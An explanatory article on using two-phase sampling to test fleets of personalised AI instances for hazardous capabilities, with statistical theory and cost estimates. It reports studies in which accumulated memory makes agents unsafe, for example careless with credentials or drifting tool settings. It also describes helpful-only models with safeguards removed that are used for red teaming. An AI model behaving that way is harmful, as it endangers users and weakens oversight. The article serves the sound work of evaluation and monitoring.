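# Two-phase sampling for testing fleets of personalised AI instances: a cheap screen on all, full tests on a weighted subsample

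## Personalised AI instances and the idea of screening before testing

Two-phase sampling, also called double sampling, is a method for studying something that is expensive to measure in a large population. Investigators first take a cheap measurement of every unit. They then draw some of the units at random, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and take the expensive measurement only on those. They weight each result by the number of units it represents. Health researchers use the method to study rare disorders, giving everyone a questionnaire and a few people a clinical interview.

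A developer trains one large language model, the base model, and serves it to millions of customers, many of whom have a version that differs from everybody else's. A personalised instance is a base model together with the memory, adapter, instructions and tools that belong to one user or customer. A fleet is all the personalised instances in service at a stated time. Developers and government institutes test models for hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or to help with biological weapons, but these tests cost far too much to repeat on every instance. Two-phase sampling is a way to learn about the whole fleet by testing a small part of it. As of October 2026, no published programme appears to apply the complete design to a fleet of AI instances. The design is supported by statistical theory, by experience with populations other than AI systems, and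 by experiments that each cover one piece of it.

### How one model becomes many

A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers set during training) and on the text it receives, and personalisation can change either.

A memory system keeps notes from earlier sessions and adds some of them to the model's input when a new request arrives. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changes in such a memory into content, structure and policy. Content changes when the agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) adds, updates or deletes a fact, or replaces a detailed episode with a summary. Structure changes when the system links separate notes into a graph, so that retrieving one note brings up others. Policy is the rule for what to store and retrieve, which some recent systems learn by reinforcement learning instead of taking it from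 a programmer. The paper, which is conceptual, argues that an error in a memory the agent rewrites stays there and later summaries build on it, whereas an error in a system that only looks up fixed documents spoils one answer.

An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that changes a base model's behaviour. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form, the developer leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. B and A together hold only a small fraction of the number of values in W, so it is practical to keep one copy of the base model and a separate adapter for each customer. Continued training, for example on a company's own documents, can go further and change W itself.

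The remaining parts of an instance are its instructions and tools. A model with a command line, a browser and a company's passwords can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot.

A test of the base model fixes all of this at the evaluator's own settings. Its result applies to an instance only if the instance's additions don't affect what the test measures. Published risk assessments mostly assess models rather than instances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment by the developer of the Claude models, focuses mostly on Claude Opus 4.6 and covers other models and a few named variants more briefly. Assessing the model is a reasonable way to save effort if its instances closely resemble each other, but the evidence on memory gives some reason to doubt that they do.

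### Evidence that memory changes behaviour

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Remembering More, Risking More* whether ordinary use, without an attacker, makes an agent with memory less safe. Counting violations over time cannot settle this. When they ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

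So they kept the same 40 probes and varied only the memory. They reset the agent, replayed the first part of a stream of interactions to build its memory, froze that memory, and gave the agent the probes. They repeated this at a checkpoint every 200 interactions. They also gave each probe to the same model with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if an automated judge found the reply with memory unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and a matching procedure traced the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. The judge agreed with human annotators in about 91% of 855 cases.

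On two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar, the rate of memory-induced violations typically rose as the memory grew. It reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for memory designs that search widely through old material, and often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that favours recent exchanges. Rates were lower on the Enron streams but showed the same trend. Shuffling the order of the interactions did not remove the rise, which suggests that the accumulated content was the main cause. In another experiment, the team gave agents access to files, credentials and a command line, and filled their memories with only routine developer conversations. Violation rates rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested.

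These rates depend on the chosen probes. One of the two probe sets consists of requests that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot run, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading the results as prevalence in deployment. Rates also rose on a random set of harmless requests, but at a lower level. For a fleet, the trend matters more than the level because two instances of the same model can differ if their memories work differently, and a single instance can change over a few months.

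*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower failure, in which personal preferences from memory leak into the settings of a professional task. If a user skims novels, the agent may choose a quick check over a comprehensive one before a large merge of a product catalogue. The team wrote 105 scenarios across seven professional domains and ran eight models on each with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased memories, which reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. They measured the share of a task's critical settings that flipped from their no-memory value to a worse one. This degradation rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories, depending on the model, and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories.

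The scenarios were designed to be worst cases. An automated loop revised each one over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, one of the eight models. Some of the effect came from wording shared between memory and task. When the team moved the biased memories to other scenarios without this overlap, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

Both studies measure behaviour, meaning how an agent handles an ordinary request, whereas a hazardous-capability test measures what a system can do when a competent person tries to get the most out of it. An agent can become careless with passwords without getting better at virology. There is less evidence that personalisation changes hazardous capability. One suggestive result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. In a task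 on designing RNA sequences, the evaluators gave several models eight scored reports from earlier attempts, which is roughly what a good memory of past work would supply. Mythos 5 and two earlier models improved on every measure except one. But these runs also had 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and twice the allowance of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the reports may not account for all of the improvement.

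### What a full test involves

A full test is the expensive evaluation of one instance for a hazardous capability. An exceedance is a full-test result above the evaluators' capability threshold. Two-phase sampling treats the full-test result as correct, which is a simplification, since even the most thorough evaluation can miss something.

Testing an instance begins with copying its state, which includes its memory, adapter, instructions and tool connections. The copied memory must be read-only, as in the experiments of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, or the test tasks would be stored as memories and influence later tasks. The tools must connect to a sealed environment instead of the customer's real accounts.

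Elicitation, the effort to bring out the system's best performance, comes next. Refusals would hide a capability, so Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the harmlessness safeguards, in some of its tests. It used this version for red teaming (in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model), trials of attack planning and part of its automated testing in chemistry and biology. With personalised instances, an adapter trained on the guarded weights may behave differently on the unguarded ones, so evaluators would also have to check that the combination still represents the instance in service.

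Elicitation also takes a great deal of computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined ten models on 71 cyber tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its sample only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A shorter version of the full test therefore uses less computing but gives systematically low scores, and the shortfall tends to be larger for newer models.

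Some tests are long because the task is long. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and completed all 32 steps in three of them. A tester who stopped after one attempt could easily have concluded that the model was unable to complete the attack.

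People do much of the grading in biology and chemistry. Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists with six specialists in language models for a 16-hour exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, and independent experts graded the plans. It also ran trials in which five teams of three, and a separate group of chemists, worked on attack scenarios with the model's help. Anthropic ran automated tasks as well, including one on predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble. That task allowed eight attempts under each of five conditions. Each attempt could use up to 24 hours and two million tokens, for a total of at most 960 hours and 80 million tokens.

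The cyber tasks give a rough cost for testing one instance. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 attempts and use at most 17.75 billion tokens. AISI puts the average cost of an attempt at the 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the highest below $60. At $10 each, the 355 attempts cost $3,550, so testing a million instances would cost $3.55 billion for a single domain of risk on a single date. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the price per attempt comes from a different selection of tasks and partly from older models. Ordinary benchmarks fall in a similar price range. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making agent tests cheaper, reports several hundred dollars for one pass of a common coding benchmark and more than $2,200 for one pass of a more expensive related benchmark with the most expensive model.

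Expert labour is even harder to scale. The crop exercise took twelve people 16 hours each, or 192 hours in total, not counting grading. Repeating it a million times would take about 96,000 working years. By contrast, running the cyber tasks on 2,000 instances would cost about $7 million at the same price per attempt, which a large developer could afford.

### The design in five steps

Suppose that a developer has a fleet of one million instances and can pay for 2,000 full tests.

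1. The developer lists the fleet. The list names every instance in service on a stated date, with the version of its base model and a record of its adapter, memory and tools. An instance that is missing from the list has no chance of selection, and the results do not cover it. The date matters because memories keep changing after it.

2. The developer screens every instance. The screen is the cheap measurement of phase one. It may be telemetry (the usage records that a service keeps anyway), a statistic computed from an adapter's weights, a classifier score or a short test. In the simplest case it splits the fleet into two groups, the flagged and unflagged strata. Suppose it flags 20,000 instances and passes 980,000. The quality of a screen lies in its sensitivity, the share of true exceedances that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of all other instances that it flags; both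 vary widely from one cheap signal to another.

3. The developer assigns inclusion probabilities. An inclusion probability is the known chance that a given instance is drawn for the full test. Flagged instances get a higher one, since exceedances are probably more common among them, but nobody in the fleet gets zero. With 1,000 tests for each stratum, the chance is 1 in 20 for a flagged instance and 1 in 980 for an unflagged one.

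4. A random number generator draws the instances, and evaluators give each of them the full test. They use the same protocol in both strata, and preferably do not know which stratum an instance came from. They also have to test every instance that the draw selects. Dropping the awkward ones, such as those whose tools are hard to copy, would change the inclusion probabilities in ways that nobody knows.

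5. The analysts weight the results and report them. The design weight of a tested instance is one divided by its inclusion probability, so it is 20 for a flagged instance and 980 for an unflagged one. It is the number of instances that the tested one stands for. Adding up the test results, each multiplied by its weight, gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the number of exceedances in the fleet, and dividing by a million gives their prevalence, the share of the fleet that exceeds the threshold. The weights undo the deliberate over-testing of the flagged stratum, on average over all the samples that the generator could have drawn. A proper report adds a margin of error and the date of the list.

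Dabas and colleagues carried out most of these steps on a small scale, using software tools instead of AI instances. To find out how many publicly available tools have settings that memory could push in a bad direction, they ran an automated scanner on 6,062 tools from a public registry. The scanner flagged 608. They then drew 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools at random and stress-tested each with GPT-5.2. Drift appeared in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. They wanted to judge how well the scanner discriminates, but the same counts also yield a weighted total.

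| Stratum | Tools | Tested | Drifted | Design weight | Estimated number susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 608 | 50 | 42 | 12.16 | 511 |
| Unflagged | 5,454 | 50 | 3 | 109.08 | 327 |
| Both | 6,062 | 100 | 45 | | 838 |

The total of 838 is 13.8% of the tools. The scanner alone would have given 10.0%, and the raw share of tested tools that drifted, 45%, is far too high because half of the tests went to the small flagged stratum. The scanner separates the two strata well (84% against 6%), but it passed so many tools that nearly two-fifths of the susceptible ones are, on this estimate, among them. That part of the total is based on three tools, and a fourth would have added 109, so the estimate of 838 needs a wide margin of error.

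### Estimating how many and finding which

The survey gives a usable estimate of how many of these tools are susceptible, but it identifies only 45 that could be repaired. By that estimate, the registry contains nearly 800 others. The scanner flagged about 470 of those, which narrows the search, but the survey gives no way to pick out the remaining 320 or so from the thousands of tools that the scanner passed.

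Full tests on a fleet have two uses, which differ in the same way. One is estimation. A regulator or a company's safety board may ask how many instances exceed the threshold, whether the number has grown since the last survey, or whether one memory design produces more such instances than another. The identity of any single instance hardly matters for these questions. The other use is to find each dangerous instance so that a team can restrict or withdraw it.

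The two aims require spending the budget differently. The natural plan for finding is to test the most suspicious instances first and work down the list until the money runs out. Tests on unflagged instances add little to this search, since they nearly always come back clean, but estimation needs them because they are the only check on what the screen has missed. If Dabas and colleagues had tested all 608 flagged tools and no others, they could have expected to find about 511 susceptible ones, more than ten times as many as they did, but they would not have known that about 300 more might exist.

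Estimation does little to protect against a very rare danger. Suppose exactly one instance in the fleet of a million exceeds the threshold, and the screen doesn't flag it. A draw of 1,000 from the 980,000 unflagged instances will include it about once in a thousand tries. The estimated number of unflagged instances above the threshold is 980 if the draw includes it and zero otherwise. The average over all possible draws is one, which is correct, but a developer makes only one draw, and a single such instance could be a catastrophe. Protection in this case depends almost entirely on the sensitivity of the screen.

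A programme can pursue both aims by testing every instance above a very high screen score and spreading the remaining tests at random over the instances below it. Those above the cutoff have an inclusion probability of one, and therefore a design weight of one, so each counts only for itself in the total. The developer can act on each of these instances as soon as its result comes in.

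## Theory: how weighting keeps the estimate unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples that the draw could produce equals the true value, though any single estimate may still be well off. The weighted total from a two-phase test is unbiased however poor the screen is, provided that every instance has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

The argument uses what survey statisticians call a design-based approach, which treats each unit's value as fixed but unknown and leaves only the selection of units to chance. *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction Techniques* (Breidt and Opsomer, 2017) describes this approach. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how memories or adapters produce hazardous capabilities. We still treat the full test as correct, and we also assume, for simplicity, that no two users share an adapter.

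### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Let yᵢ be 1 if instance i would exceed the threshold in a full test, and 0 if it would not. The number of exceedances in the fleet, T, is the sum of yᵢ over all N instances. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of instance i. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, is

T̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the tested instances.

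The proof that it is unbiased takes a few lines. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the draw selects instance i and 0 if it does not. Untested instances then contribute nothing, and the same estimator becomes a sum over the whole fleet:

T̂ = Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over all N instances.

Both yᵢ and πᵢ are fixed, so only Iᵢ changes from one draw to the next. It equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so its average is πᵢ. The average of T̂ is therefore Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ, which is Σ yᵢ, or T.

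The cancellation requires every πᵢ to be above zero. The textbook chapter *Chapter 4 Unequal probability sampling* states this condition at the start of the same proof. The screen matters to the proof only because it helps to set πᵢ, so the proof would hold even if the screen flagged instances at random. Lumley (2019), in *Two-phase sampling*, gives the same rule as practical advice to medical researchers, saying that they may favour the most interesting people in any way they like if everyone has a chance of selection and the researchers know what that chance is.

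### An example fleet

In the earlier example, the screen flags 20,000 of the fleet's 1,000,000 instances. If 10% of the flagged instances and 0.1% of the unflagged ones exceed the threshold, there are 2,000 exceedances among the flagged instances and 980 among the unflagged. The screen therefore flags 2,000 of the 2,980 exceedances, a sensitivity of 67%. All of these figures are illustrative assumptions, and a real developer would not know the two rates.

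The developer now gives 325 of the 2,000 full tests to the flagged stratum and 1,675 to the unflagged one, rather than dividing them equally. This split gives the smallest variance under these assumptions. On average, the developer would find 32.5 exceedances among the flagged instances tested and about 1.7 among the unflagged. Suppose the developer finds 33 and 2.

| Stratum | Instances | True exceedances (assumed) | Tests | Design weight | Found | Estimated exceedances |
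|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 2,000 | 325 | 61.5 | 33 | 2,031 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 980 | 1,675 | 585 | 2 | 1,170 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 2,980 | 2,000 | | 35 | 3,201 |

The estimate of 3,201 exceedances is 7% above the true total of 2,980. Without the weights, 35 exceedances in 2,000 tests would give an estimate of 17,500 for the fleet. Testing all 20,000 flagged instances and no others would miss 980 exceedances.

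Ignoring the weights can also reverse a comparison between groups. Lumley illustrates this with records of 4,028 children treated for Wilms' tumour, a kidney cancer. He simulated a sample of 1,200 that included every child who relapsed, every child whose local hospital had reported an unfavourable tissue type, and 379 of the remaining 3,207. When he analysed this sample without weights, an unfavourable tissue type appeared to lower the odds of relapse at the earliest stage of the disease by about 30%. With weights, it appeared to multiply the odds by nearly four, close to the 4.3 from a plain random sample of the same size. A developer who compared two memory designs in an unweighted sample of mostly suspicious instances could make the same mistake.

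### How far off a single estimate can be

The variance of an estimator measures how widely its values scatter from draw to draw. Its square root is the standard error, a typical size for the error of one estimate. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimator under any design, Breidt and Opsomer give

Var(T̂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) yᵢyⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ),

where πᵢⱼ is the chance that the draw selects both i and j, and both sums cover the whole fleet. The formula becomes much simpler for a stratified draw, in which the developer takes a fixed number of instances, nₕ, at random from the Nₕ instances in each stratum h:

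Var(T̂) = Σₕ Nₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) Sₕ² / nₕ.

Here Sₕ² is the variance of the results within the stratum. For a yes-or-no result it is almost exactly pₕ(1 − pₕ), where pₕ is the share of instances in the stratum that exceed the threshold. The factor (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the tests cover the whole stratum. *Chapter 4 Stratified simple random sampling*, from a textbook with examples from soil surveys, derives the equivalent formula for a mean.

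In the example fleet, the flagged stratum contributes a standard error of 330 instances and the unflagged stratum one of 756. Because variances add, the standard error of the total is √(330² + 756²), or about 825. The unflagged stratum accounts for 84% of the variance, even though it holds a third of the exceedances and receives five-sixths of the tests, because it is 49 times larger than the flagged stratum and the variance formula squares stratum size.

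TheEstimate's precision depends on the quality of the screen. With no screen, an estimate from 2,000 tests on a plain random sample would have a standard error of about 1,218. With a worthless screen that flagged 20,000 instances at random, followed by the same 325 and 1,675 tests, the standard error would be slightly higher, at about 1,305. All three designs are unbiased, but the useful screen cuts the standard error by about a third compared with no screen.

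An analyst who doesn't know the true rates substitutes the sample rates, 33 in 325 and 2 in 1,675, which gives an estimated standard error of 891. The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1,450 to 4,950 here. This interval contains the true figure of 2,980, but its upper end is more than three times its lower end. The calculation also needs at least two tests in each stratum, because variation can't be estimated from a single result.

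### The difference estimator

Many screens produce a score instead of a flag. Suppose that the developer can turn the score into a prediction mᵢ, the chance that instance i exceeds the threshold. The difference estimator adds up the predictions for the whole fleet and corrects the sum with the tested instances:

T̂(diff) = Σ mᵢ over the whole fleet + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ over the tested instances.

Dividing by N turns this into an estimate of prevalence: the average prediction plus a weighted correction.

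Wrong predictions do not bias the estimate either. The first sum, Σ mᵢ, is the same in every draw. The second is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applied to the prediction errors, yᵢ − mᵢ, so by the earlier proof its average is Σ yᵢ − Σ mᵢ. Adding the two cancels Σ mᵢ and leaves T. Breidt and Opsomer's one condition is that the prediction method must not depend on the sample. A developer could meet it by fitting the predictions to last quarter's full tests and applying them to this quarter's draw.

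Suppose a screen assigns a 30% chance of exceedance to every flagged instance and zero to every unflagged one. The predictions add up to 6,000 exceedances, about twice the true number. For the 325 flagged instances tested, the predicted total is 97.5 exceedances but the actual total is 33, a shortfall of 64.5. Multiplied by the weight of 61.5, this shortfall lowers the estimate by 3,969. The two exceedances among the tested unflagged instances raise it by 1,170 after weighting. The corrected estimate is 6,000 − 3,969 + 1,170 = 3,201.

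This equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate because, in a stratified draw of fixed size, a prediction that is the same for everyone in a stratum adds and subtracts the same amount. The variance of the difference estimator depends on the spread of the errors yᵢ − mᵢ, where the earlier formula has the spread of yᵢ. The difference estimator can therefore improve on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator only if the predictions vary within a stratum and follow the results there.

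The improvement can be small when exceedances are rare. Suppose the score correctly divides the flagged stratum into 4,000 instances with a 40% chance of exceedance and 16,000 with a 2.5% chance. The flagged stratum's variance falls by a quarter, but the standard error of the fleet total falls only from 825 to 808, because most of the variance comes from the unflagged stratum. To make much difference there, predictions would have to distinguish the stratum's 980 exceedances from its other instances far more sharply than the score does in the flagged stratum.

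Predictions that vary a lot without following the results add noise to the estimate. For example, giving each unflagged instance a random score between 0 and 0.2 would raise that stratum's standard error from 756 to about 1,575, though the estimate would still be unbiased. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states that with poor predictions the variance approaches that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is true if the predictions hardly vary.

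Machine learning researchers call this construction prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a few trusted labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the name, identifies its estimator of a mean as the difference estimator from survey sampling. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas are identical for a simple random sample and traces the difference estimator to work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman in 1976. The guarantee therefore has a long record in official statistics and does not depend on anything peculiar to AI models.

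A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a tuning factor, λ. The best value of λ is the covariance of the predictions with the results, divided by the variance of the predictions. It is close to one for good predictions and close to zero for useless ones, so useless predictions add little noise. Analysts usually have to estimate λ from the tested sample, which makes the estimator only approximately unbiased, though the bias becomes negligible in large samples. The same is true when they fit the predictions to that sample, which Breidt and Opsomer describe as the normal situation because good predictions from an independent source are rare. A developer with two exceedances in the unflagged stratum has little basis for treating the sample as large enough to make the bias negligible.

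*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the unequal-probability form to AI evaluation. A cheap "weak rater" scores every case, and an expensive "strong rater" scores some, with each case having its own known probability of selection. The estimator divides the disagreement between the two raters by that probability, as the difference estimator does. The units are inputs with their responses, whereas a fleet survey's units are whole instances, but the proof is the same.

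### Screening all of the fleet or a part of it

Classical double sampling begins with a sample. *Chapter 11 Two-phase random sampling* gives the example of LUCAS, the European Union's land use survey. Its first phase classifies points on a 2 km grid using photographs, satellite images and fieldwork, and its second phase draws a stratified subsample of those points. Because the first phase classifies only the grid points and not all the land, the sizes of the strata are also estimates.

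The estimate's error has two parts. The first would remain even if investigators ran the full test on the entire first-phase sample, and the second comes from testing only a subsample. The variances of the two parts add up to the total variance. Each unit's weight is the inverse of its selection probability in the first phase multiplied by the inverse of its selection probability in the second. Merkouris (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling*, requires both probabilities to be above zero.

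If a developer screens every instance, the first phase involves no sampling, so the first part of the error is zero. The stratum sizes are exact counts, and the design becomes an ordinary stratified sample. The single-phase variance formula was therefore enough for the example fleet.

If the developer screened a random 100,000 instances instead of the full million, the first part of the error would return. In the example, with the same 325 and 1,675 full tests, this would raise the standard error only from 825 to about 826. A screen of 100,000 instances estimates the sizes of the strata fairly accurately, so nearly all of the uncertainty still comes from the small number of full tests. Estimation alone therefore hardly justifies a complete screen of this fleet, but a partial screen would find far fewer dangerous instances. On average, it would flag only 200 of the 2,000 exceedances that a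 complete screen flags.

Screening every instance removes the first part of the error only for questions about the fleet on the list date. A developer may instead want to know how often a memory design produces exceedances in general, including in future instances. Mozer notes that survey methods are usually used for the first kind of question and prediction-powered inference for the second. For the second kind, the existing fleet is a sample, and its chance variation adds to the error. With a million instances the addition is small, equivalent to a standard error of about 55 exceedances.

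*Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (Harada and Taguri, 2025) distinguishes drawing a fixed number of units per stratum from Poisson sampling, which selects each unit by an independent random trial. Poisson sampling suits a service in which new instances keep appearing, since the system can decide whether to select each one as it arrives. The number of tests then varies from draw to draw, and the standard error in the example would rise slightly, to about 833.

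### How a programme loses its known probabilities

The simplest failure occurs when the developer excludes some instances from the draw, so they have no chance of selection. The average estimate then falls short by the number of exceedances among them, and testing more of the other instances does not reduce the shortfall. In LUCAS, investigators measured soil properties at about 22,000 of the survey's points, but the chances of selection for this subsample were either zero or unknown. The textbook chapter concludes that estimates for the soil of Europe can therefore come only from a statistical model. Those estimates are valid only if the model is right, and a random draw is meant to avoid that dependence.

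Missing telemetry can exclude a group of instances by accident. Some customers switch off usage records, and some instances may run where the developer collects none. If the software that prepares the draw discards records with missing values, these instances drop out unnoticed. The developer can instead put them in their own stratum or count them as unflagged. Either way, the estimate remains unbiased as long as they stay in the draw with a known probability.

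Refused access is harder to correct for. A customer's contract may forbid copying its instance. The chance that such an instance receives a full test is then the chance that it is drawn multiplied by the chance that the customer agrees, and the second chance is unknown. Suppose that evaluators gain access to 90% of the harmless instances they draw but only 60% of those that would exceed the threshold. If they treat the accessible instances as a random sample of each stratum, the estimate for the example fleet averages about 2,030 instead of 2,980.

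Survey organisations often adjust for refusals by giving more weight to the respondents who most resemble the refusers. *Two-phase (double) sampling*, a guide to the survey-weighting software weightflow, places this adjustment after the second-phase draw and recalculates it whenever the sampling error is estimated. The adjustment is valid only if refusers and respondents in the same class have the same rate of exceedance, which cannot be confirmed from the data. A better remedy is a further phase of sampling, a use that Merkouris says has become more common. If 200 customers refuse, the developer can choose 50 of them at random and make every effort to gain access, such as by running the tests on the customer's premises. The developer then multiplies the weights of those 50 by four. This restores the known probabilities only if the developer gains access to all 50.

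An instance may also change between the screen and the test. An outdated screen score does not in itself bias the estimate, because the inclusion probability was fixed at the draw, but the full test then measures a different instance from the one on the list. The memory experiments showed that behaviour can shift as interactions accumulate, so a three-month survey would mix results from different states of the fleet. The developer can avoid this by copying every selected instance on the list date and testing the copies. Changes caused by selection are worse. If a customer learns of the test and clears the memory, or if engineers repair flagged instances before the evaluators reach them, the results no longer describe the fleet that the draw represented.

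The measuring instruments can drift too. Lumley warns that laboratory equipment may change over time, and if one group's samples are processed later than another's, the drift looks like a difference between the groups. Evaluators can prevent this by testing flagged and unflagged instances in random order. The difference estimator has another weakness, because both of its sums must use the same predictions. Mozer points out that providers often update language models without notice, so one version may score the fleet and another the tested sample. If the second version's scores are higher by an average of only 0.001, the estimate for a million instances is too low by 1,000, a third of the true total in the example.

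Adding hand-picked instances causes the opposite error. Suppose that security staff add ten unflagged instances that worry them, and four exceed the threshold. An analyst who pools these with the random draw gets 6 exceedances in 1,685 tests and estimates about 3,490 in the unflagged stratum, when the true number is 980. Staff can still test any instance they like. If they name the instances that worry them before the draw, these can form a separate stratum that the evaluators test in full. If the suspicion arises later, the developer should act on the result but leave it out of the weighted total, unless the random draw also selected that instance.

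### Large weights, and finding nothing

A selection probability above zero is enough for the proof, but a very small one makes the estimate nearly useless. If each of 10,000 trusted instances had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, about nine draws in ten would include none of them. If a draw did include one and it exceeded the threshold, it would add 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the number of instances in the group. The error formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues divides the squared disagreement between the raters by the inclusion probability, so low probabilities increase the error most where the cheap rater is often wrong. Harada and Taguri therefore assume a fixed minimum probability.

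Kish's design effect, which statisticians often use to summarise the effect of unequal weights, is misleading here. In weightflow, it is one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). For the example fleet it is 1.15, which would make the 2,000 tests equivalent to only 1,740 tests with equal weights. But the stratified design has less than half the variance of an equal-probability draw of 2,000. The design effect does not reflect this because it is calculated from the weights alone, without regard to why they differ.

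Analysts often trim large weights by setting a cap and reducing every weight above it. If the analyst caps the unflagged weights at 300 instead of 585, each unflagged exceedance adds less to the total, and the standard error drops from 825 to about 509. But the estimate now averages about 2,500, nearly 480 too low. The typical error, counting both scatter and bias, still falls to about 700. Trimming is nevertheless a poor choice for a safety survey, because it always undercounts the exceedances that the screen missed, and this bias does not shrink if the developer repeats the survey every quarter and averages the results. Analysts sometimes spread the trimmed weight over the other units so that the weights still add up to the population. Here that weight would have to go to the flagged instances, and the estimate would jump to about 50,000.

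In the example, the tests could also find no exceedances in the unflagged stratum. If one instance in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that 1,675 random tests all miss is 0.999 to the power of 1,675, or about 19%. The stratum's estimate and estimated variance are then both zero, because all the results are the same. With 33 exceedances among the flagged instances, the analyst would report a total of 2,031 with a 95% interval from about 1,380 to 2,680, which excludes the true total of 2,980. Draws like this one make the nominal 95% interval miss the true total about 15% of the time, from this cause alone.

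The usual interval assumes that estimates follow a bell-shaped curve around the true value, an assumption that fails when the count is only zero, one or two. An exact calculation instead finds the highest rate at which a result of zero is still plausible. If the rate were about 0.18%, 1,675 tests would find no exceedances only 5% of the time. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the unflagged stratum contains at most about 1,750 exceedances, a limit that covers the true 980. To cut the chance of finding none from 19% to 5%, the developer would need about 3,000 tests in that stratum alone.

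## Theory: what to spend on the screen and whom to test

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to use, and its precision depends on how the developer divides the budget. Money spent on screening is not available for full tests, and each full test of a flagged instance leaves one fewer for the unflagged stratum. Jerzy Neyman worked out both trade-offs in 1938. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* (Kuusela, 2011) describes double (two-phase) sampling as Neyman's last contribution to survey sampling and as the central idea for the statisticians who designed the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey.

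Neyman (1952), in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*, reprinted the paper. In his set-up, the cheap first phase covers only a random sample. For a fleet, let n be the number of full tests, at a price of cₜ each, and M the number of instances screened, at cₛ each. The budget is

C = cₜn + cₛM.

If the developer divides the tests well among the strata, the variance of the estimated prevalence is approximately

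a²/n + b²/M.

Here a is the average standard deviation within the strata, and b² is the variance between them. In both, each stratum counts in proportion to its size. More tests reduce the first term and more screens reduce the second. The budget is at its best division when one more dollar would reduce the variance equally on either side, which gives

M/n = (b/a) × √(cₜ/cₛ).

The developer should therefore screen more instances per test if the strata differ more from each other or if screening is cheaper.

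Even the best division can be worse than no screen. In Neyman's first example, the expensive measurement costs four times as much as the cheap one, and the budget covers either 125 expensive measurements or 144 cheap ones and 89 expensive ones. The second plan has nearly 6% more variance. Neyman attributed this to the strata differing little compared with the variation inside them, and to the two prices being too close together. He then made the expensive measurement cost 40 times as much as the cheap one and raised the budget so that it still covered 125 expensive measurements. By his formula, double sampling then has about a third less variance than using the whole budget on expensive measurements.

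Neyman's formula applies to any numerical measurement. In 1970 Tenenbein treated the case closest to a fleet survey, a yes-or-no property measured by a fallible classifier and an exact one. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, credit him with choosing both sample sizes by weighing cost against precision. The *dub* function in PracTools, a package for the statistical language R, now calculates the size of each phase from the two unit costs, the budget and a description of the strata.

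### Dividing the tests among the strata

Suppose that the developer has already screened the fleet and has a fixed amount to spend on tests. Stratum h contains Nₕ instances, its results have a standard deviation of Sₕ, and a test there costs cₕ. With nₕ tests, the stratum adds about Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ to the variance of the fleet total. One more test reduces that contribution by about Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ², so the reduction per dollar is

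Nₕ²Sₕ² / (nₕ²cₕ).

If this figure were higher in one stratum than in another, the developer could improve the estimate by moving money to the first. At the best division it is the same everywhere, which means that

nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ / √cₕ.

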